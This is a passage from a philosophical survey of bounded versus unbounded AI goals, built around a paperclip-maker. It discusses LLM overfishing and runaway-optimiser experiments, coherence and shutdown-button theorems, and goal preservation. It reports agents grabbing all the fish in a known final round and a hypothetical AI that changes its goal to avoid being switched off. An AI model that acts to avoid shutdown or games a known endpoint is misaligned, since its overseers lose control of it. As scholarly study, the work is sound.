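In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that the hint improved performance notably, but models that went wrong usually didn't recover. They think the failures look like those of a runaway optimiser.

The resemblance may be superficial. The rewards in the first task fell as a quantity moved away from its target, so a model that overshot by thousands was not maximising its reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider the possible explanation that the models copy the pattern of their own recent answers. This fits the second run in the table well, since 15, 20, 25, 30 is an easy series to continue. They also suggest that models fall back on maximising when uncertain, but they don't claim to have established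 the mechanism.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) offers some indirect support for the copying explanation. In a simulated stock-trading task, recent models kept pursuing the goal of maximising profit under pressure to abandon it. But when they continued from a record in which a weaker model had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too. That goal was unbounded, so the experiment can't show whether the same models would stay within a limit.

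It is also unclear how common the failures in *BioBlue* were. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their excerpts to illustrate what can go wrong and give no overall failure rates, and some runs succeeded to the end. Both models tested date from 2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026.

*SimulCost* (2026) describes tests in which models choose settings for physics simulations. Some models reached an adequate result early but kept looking for the optimal one, although they had been told that every attempt used money or computing time. Others stopped too soon, accepting the first adequate result without noticing signs that something was wrong with it.

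Results are more mixed when models share a resource. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), several copies of a model fished from the same lake for twelve simulated months. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took less than half the fish in the first month and kept the lake stocked throughout. GPT-4o mini and several others typically took more than 70% and had no fish left within two months. When GPT-4o mini had a renewable resource to itself in the *BioBlue* tests, it tended to take too little. Its overfishing may therefore have been due more to sharing the lake than to a general tendency to maximise.

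A lake that still has fish after a year doesn't prove that the agents have limited goals either. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which presents a method for coordinating groups of language models, extends a similar game to 120 rounds. Agents using the method took almost exactly the sustainable half in ordinary rounds and kept the stock at its maximum. Near the end, they took nearly everything in a single round. They knew when the game would end, so this was the best plan for a maximiser. Agents that wanted only a fixed number of fish a year would have left the rest in the lake.

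### What a limit leaves open

Capping a goal at an attainable level helps most when the uncapped goal has no best time to finish. If the owner of the EverBetter Wine wants 100 units of enjoyment and has no use for more, drinking it at any time from the hundredth year onwards is good enough. But the owner then has no reason to prefer the hundredth year to the thousandth. Like the agents in the procrastination paradox, the owner also needs a deadline or a slight preference for finishing sooner.

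For people who need something to live for, a limit may make matters worse. If Setiya's scientist decided in advance that five discoveries were enough, she would finish sooner and still have to find something else to do. A range-keeping goal, such as keeping a laboratory running, would suit her better because, like running Kauppinen's dog shelter, it is never completed.

Designers also need a reason to choose a particular limit. A clip-maker that aims for exactly 100 clips, and is certain of its count, stops with its body intact, while one that aims for exactly 110 does not. Wanting clips is no reason to prefer 100. Designers who choose 100 so that the machine survives have already decided that its survival is worth more than ten clips, and they could have written that into the goal directly.

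## Where the views divide, and what would decide between them

People disagree about whether it is more coherent for the clip-maker to stop at 100 clips or go on to 110, but they mostly accept the same facts about it. They differ over what consistency requires, what counts as self-defeat, whether an agent has to keep its goals, and whether to judge an agent by its whole plan or by each choice.

### What consistency requires

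In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem about consistent preferences. It assumes four axioms about an agent's preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity. Independence means that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion doesn't change that preference. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, one can give each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value.

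Suppose the clip-maker prefers 110 clips and no machine to 100 clips and an idle machine. Suppose also that, whatever it does, there is an even chance that an earthquake will destroy the machine and all its clips. The independence axiom implies that it must still prefer to take itself apart. No axiom requires the agent to exist in the outcomes it prefers, so "110 clips and no machine" can have the highest utility of any outcome.

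A machine that gave its survival absolute priority over clips would violate the theorem's continuity axiom. It would prefer 110 clips to 100 if it survived either way, but it would refuse to take any risk with its survival for the extra ten. Continuity requires some gamble between surviving with 110 clips and not surviving to be exactly as good as surviving with 100 for certain. Violating the axiom in this way seems a poor reason to call the machine irrational, but it does show that the axioms don't favour survival.

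Thornley's theorems about shutdown buttons don't have this bias either. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) lists six conditions behind one of them, including transitivity and a weakened form of independence. If an agent meets these conditions, whether it tries to prevent or cause a press of the button depends only on whether it prefers what it expects from staying on or from shutting down.

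Consistency does rule out some combinations of preferences. Someone with mixed feelings about the clip-maker might hold all three of these:

- Taking the whole body apart, for 110 clips, is better than taking half of it apart, for 105, because half a machine is no use to anyone.
- Taking half of it apart is better than stopping at 100, because that adds five clips and still leaves some of the machine.
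- Stopping at 100 is better than taking the whole body apart, because ten clips aren't worth a machine.

If a machine has these preferences, and each is strong enough that the machine would give up a clip to get the plan it prefers, a trader can use it as a money pump, taking three clips each time the machine trades through all three plans. The trader has to do this before the machine carries out any of the plans, because a machine that has taken itself apart can't trade. The loss suggests that the machine must drop one of the preferences, but it doesn't show which one. Reversing the first makes 105 clips the best plan, reversing the second makes it 100, and reversing the third makes it 110.

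The machine might also have no settled preference between 110 clips without a machine and 100 with one. If it were indifferent, adding a single clip to either option would make it choose that option, but this machine would still be undecided. Its preferences are incomplete, so the theorem, which has completeness as an axiom, doesn't apply to it. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether completeness was a suitable idealisation.

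An undecided machine can end up worse off through a series of trades. Suppose it plans to stop at 100 clips. A trader offers to swap this plan for one that makes 110 clips and leaves no machine, and then to swap that for one that makes 99 and leaves the machine intact. The machine has no preference against either swap, but if it accepts both, it ends up with a worse plan than it started with. It could avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen has worked out a rule for successive choices that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

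Writers on AI safety often cite theorems which supposedly show that unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. Thornley makes the broader complaint in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result describes agents that satisfy the axioms, and doesn't show that agents who violate them will lose anything. A commenter replied that Thornley needs a more compelling case against completeness, and against other ways of showing that such agents can be exploited. This dispute doesn't affect the original clip-maker, because counting clips gives it complete preferences.

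The AI researcher Rohin Shah has a different doubt, which is that consistency alone says almost nothing about how an agent behaves. Take any agent and the program it follows. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the program would choose a after h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score, so it counts as maximising U. This is true even of a robot that only twitches. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the same point about an "agent" that does nothing.

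The formula needs a correction for agents that can end themselves, because the steps after their end add nothing to the total. Suppose the clip-maker's program runs for 110 hours, after which no machine remains, but requires a machine with a jammed arm to stand still until the world ends at hour 1,000. The machine could then score far more by jamming its own arm, losing one point but gaining a point an hour for standing still. We can avoid this by assigning a utility of 1 to every complete history in which the machine always follows its program, and 0 to every other history. With this utility function, a clip-maker can consistently stop at 100 or 110, or make 37 clips and then spin on the spot.

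Consistency constrains an agent's behaviour further only if we limit what the agent may care about. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks something up on a walk and would rather eat it, unless its owner has asked it to stop, in which case it prefers to drop it. Similarly, a clip-maker could prefer making 110 clips to making 100 unless someone had asked it to stop at 100. Its preferences would be consistent as long as it was allowed to care about the request.

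Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah and thinks the arguments do push agents towards consistently bringing about the outcomes they favour. Training may add to this push, since an agent that likes going round in circles will do badly if its designers grade it on results. But pushing an agent to get results is not the same as pushing it to survive, since a machine that turns itself into the last ten clips is still highly goal-directed.

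To show that the machine is inconsistent, a critic needs evidence from its other choices. Suppose it takes itself apart today for ten paperclips, but yesterday it gave up twenty to avoid a scratch that would not have affected its work. If it cares only about the number of paperclips, at least one of those choices was a mistake. A defender could always say that it also cares about something else that differed between the two days, but would then have to identify it.

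### When an aim defeats itself

In the first part of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit distinguishes two ways an aim can be self-defeating. It is directly self-defeating if agents do worse by it when they successfully follow it, and indirectly self-defeating if they do worse by it because they try, or are disposed to try, to achieve it. Parfit was writing about theories of what people have reason to do, but the distinction applies equally well to a machine's goal.

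A lone clip-maker that chooses one plan can't be directly self-defeating. It follows its goal successfully by choosing the available plan that scores highest, so no other available plan can score higher. This holds whether it counts clips, clip-hours or working time. The best plans for clips and clip-hours use up its body, but that loss doesn't itself lower the score because neither measure counts machines.

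Direct self-defeat needs several agents or a series of choices. Suppose two clip-makers share a seam with enough metal for 100 clips, and each wants to make as many clips as it can itself. If both dig carefully, each makes 50. If only one snatches, it makes 60 and the other makes 20, because snatching ruins some of the metal. If both snatch, each makes 30. Snatching is better for each machine whatever the other does, so if both follow their goals successfully, each makes 30 clips when it could have made 50. Parfit calls such cases directly collectively self-defeating. The problem disappears if both machines want as many clips as possible regardless of who makes them. Careful digging is then best for each whatever the other does, and they make 100 between them.

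An indirect charge against the lone clip-maker can succeed in some circumstances. Suppose its owner has another 500 units of metal, can read the machine's program, and will hand over the metal only to a machine that won't take itself apart. A machine whose only goal is to make as many clips as possible gets none of this metal and makes 110 clips, while one with a fixed aversion to dismantling itself makes 600. Measured in clip-hours, at one clip an hour, the aversion raises the total from 103,895 to 419,700.

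The extra metal doesn't help a machine that values working time, since 100 units are already enough to keep it working for all 1,000 hours. But it might lose working time by timing itself. If timing takes a tenth of every hour and doesn't count as work, the machine works for only 900 hours. A machine that didn't value working time, but that someone had set to run slowly, would work for all 1,000.

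Parfit didn't think indirect self-defeat refutes an aim. One of his examples is a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She works so hard that she becomes exhausted, and she would be happier if she worked a little less. But if she cared less about the books, she would find the work boring and be even less happy. If she ought to aim at her own happiness, then she ought not to become someone who always puts her happiness first. Likewise, given its goal of making clips, the machine with the suspicious owner should acquire an aversion to dismantling itself, if it can.

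People sometimes speak of self-defeat when an agent has only made a mistake. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leaves out the risk that an agent will break down. A real AI would depend on power plants and factories that it didn't fully understand, and it might destroy something that kept it running because it mistook it for spare material. Neyer thinks this danger could make an AI very gentle with everything around it, though commenters replied that a sufficiently capable one would get around the problem. A clip-maker that melts down its own arm because it thinks the arm is scrap has failed to pursue its goal successfully, but it needs more accurate beliefs rather than a different goal.

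To decide whether a goal defeats itself, one has to choose a measure and compare how well agents do on it with and without the goal. How they compare is a factual question, though perhaps a hard one. The answer doesn't settle whether achieving the goal harms some other aim, such as having a purpose, which is Setiya's concern.

### Does having a goal give a reason to keep it?

If a goal can give an agent reason to change itself, perhaps an agent about to finish could change its goal and avoid the end. After its hundredth clip, the clip-maker could switch its goal from making clips to guarding the ones it has, and keep its body.

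Most writers on the subject expect an optimiser to refuse to change its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Since it hasn't switched yet, it would compare the two goals by which will lead to more paperclips, and would probably keep the old one. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a stronger argument, that a pure maximiser able to foresee the effects would never choose to alter its utility function. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds only that rationality gives agents a bias towards preserving their desires.

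Miller and colleagues conclude that a rational machine should change its goal if, and only if, it expects the change to serve the goal it has now, so "never" is too strong. In their example, programmers may switch off their paperclip machine because they are afraid of it. The machine considers promising to look after them, but they would realise that it would break the promise as soon as it was safe. So it rewrites its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it expects this to result in more paperclips. Such a change will usually serve the current goal only if other agents can see at least part of the machine's goal and treat it differently as a result, as the clip-maker's owner does.

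Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, think that rationality doesn't require even this much loyalty to a goal. Their argument concerns only means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, and not ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day without pressing it, and leaves the wall half finished. On the first day she was taking the means to her goal, and on the second she no longer had the goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never failed to take the means required by a goal she had at the time.

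Other work on practical reason gives this some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses a "wide-scope" reading of the requirement to take the means to one's ends. On this reading, someone who isn't taking the necessary means can comply by taking them, by dropping the end, or by ceasing to believe they are necessary. Raz (2005) argues in *Instrumental Rationality* that reasons come from the value of what people do, and that merely having a goal doesn't provide a reason. If he is right, having a goal presumably doesn't give anyone a reason to keep it either.

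Critics reply that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and keeping that goal was a necessary means to getting one. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that means-rationality normally forbids people to deprive themselves of means they will need later, as Marian would if she threw away the paint. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails to achieve the goal, the agent no longer has it. The critics answer that people are irrational if they don't take the necessary means, whether or not they have failed to achieve the goal yet.

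The two sides are in effect adding up the future differently. Let s(t) be the state of the world at time t, V(t) the agent's goal at that time, and V(0) the goal it has now. An agent could rank its plans by either of these sums:

Σ V(0)(s(t)) or Σ V(t)(s(t))

The critics have in mind the first sum, which judges every later state by the agent's present goal, so losing that goal usually lowers the score. An agent that used the second would want to switch at once to whatever goal was easiest to satisfy. The clip-maker, for example, could adopt the goal of making just one clip. Southan and colleagues say only that giving up a goal breaks no rule of means-rationality. They don't claim that agents should or will switch goals in this way, and they accept that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it.

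Some critics also doubt that Marian ever had a goal in the usual sense. If someone tells their boss that their goal is to finish a report, but wouldn't mind losing all interest in it before it was done, the boss might reasonably feel misled. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and a terminal goal as one the agent doesn't pursue for the sake of something else. He wants these definitions to cover a superintelligence that might not care about things the way people do. He agrees that the best way to challenge the argument is to dispute what it means to have a goal.

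The exception for goals also seems to cover death. Suppose a robot on its way to fetch coffee deliberately walks off a roof. It never fails at a goal it still has, because by the time the coffee doesn't arrive, the robot no longer exists. If Southan and colleagues accept this, means-rationality doesn't require an agent to stay alive, even when its work is half done. If they don't, they need to explain why losing a goal excuses an agent but dying doesn't, since dying also removes the goal.

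The usual view implies that, after clip 100, the clip-maker should refuse to become a guard, since switching would mean making ten fewer clips. On Southan and colleagues' view, either choice would be means-rational, though their argument gives the clip-maker no reason to switch. The two sides nearly agree about an agent that has already succeeded and survived. A machine that wanted exactly 100 clips, and has them, loses nothing by taking up a new goal unless the clips might one day need replacing. The clip-maker with a plastic body and no metal is almost as free to change its goal, but even a slight chance of another delivery of metal gives it a reason to keep that goal, as well as a reason to survive.

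They disagree most about an agent that is close to finishing. Suppose a lexicographer has reached the letter Y after forty years and gives up the dictionary because he dreads having nothing to do afterwards. By the goal he had when he decided, this is a terrible waste. Southan and colleagues would say that he hasn't violated means-rationality, and that any criticism has to be about his choice of ends. (It would be an odd choice, since giving up the dictionary would leave him with nothing to do even sooner.)

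The philosopher Haase, discussing Sergio Tenenbaum's book *Rational Powers in Action*, asks whether an agent may give up all its ends at once. He objects that Tenenbaum's theory seems to make this instrumentally irrational. Even if it is, an agent that completes its last goal hasn't given that goal up. Haase holds that when someone is building a house, their reasoning properly concludes with finishing it. Finishing therefore differs from losing interest, although both can leave an agent with no ends.

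Much of the dispute depends on what it means to have a goal. If it means ranking possible futures, an agent that gives up its goal is usually choosing a future it ranks lower, and the critics are right. An optimiser has goals in this sense by definition. If it means intending to bring something about, and the goal lasts only as long as the intention, Southan and colleagues have a better case, and this may be closer to how people have goals. For an actual machine, we would have to find out whether it judges a change of goal by the goal it has before the change, which depends on how its designers built and trained it.

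### Whole plans and single choices

Judging the original clip-maker's plan as a whole gives the same result as judging it clip by clip, because each clip adds one to the count and together the clips make up the best plan. The same is true of Koopmans's population when it doesn't discount.

In Satan's apple, Arntzenius and colleagues judge Eve's choices one at a time, while Meacham judges the strategy she would have bound herself to at the start. Thornley's shutdown theorem fits the first approach because it assumes backward induction, in which an agent predicts its later choices and uses the predictions to decide what to do now. Thorstad notes that some theorists reject this principle. The undecided clip-maker that refuses any option worse than one it has given up is closer to Meacham's view, because it considers its earlier choices as well as what lies ahead.

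Views about people's lives divide in a similar way. Setiya considers each project separately and finds that completing it removes one source of purpose. Kauppinen looks at how one project prepares for the next, so he can count the same completion as progress. Nguyen's players do some of each, choosing a game for the sake of the whole experience and then choosing each move in order to win.
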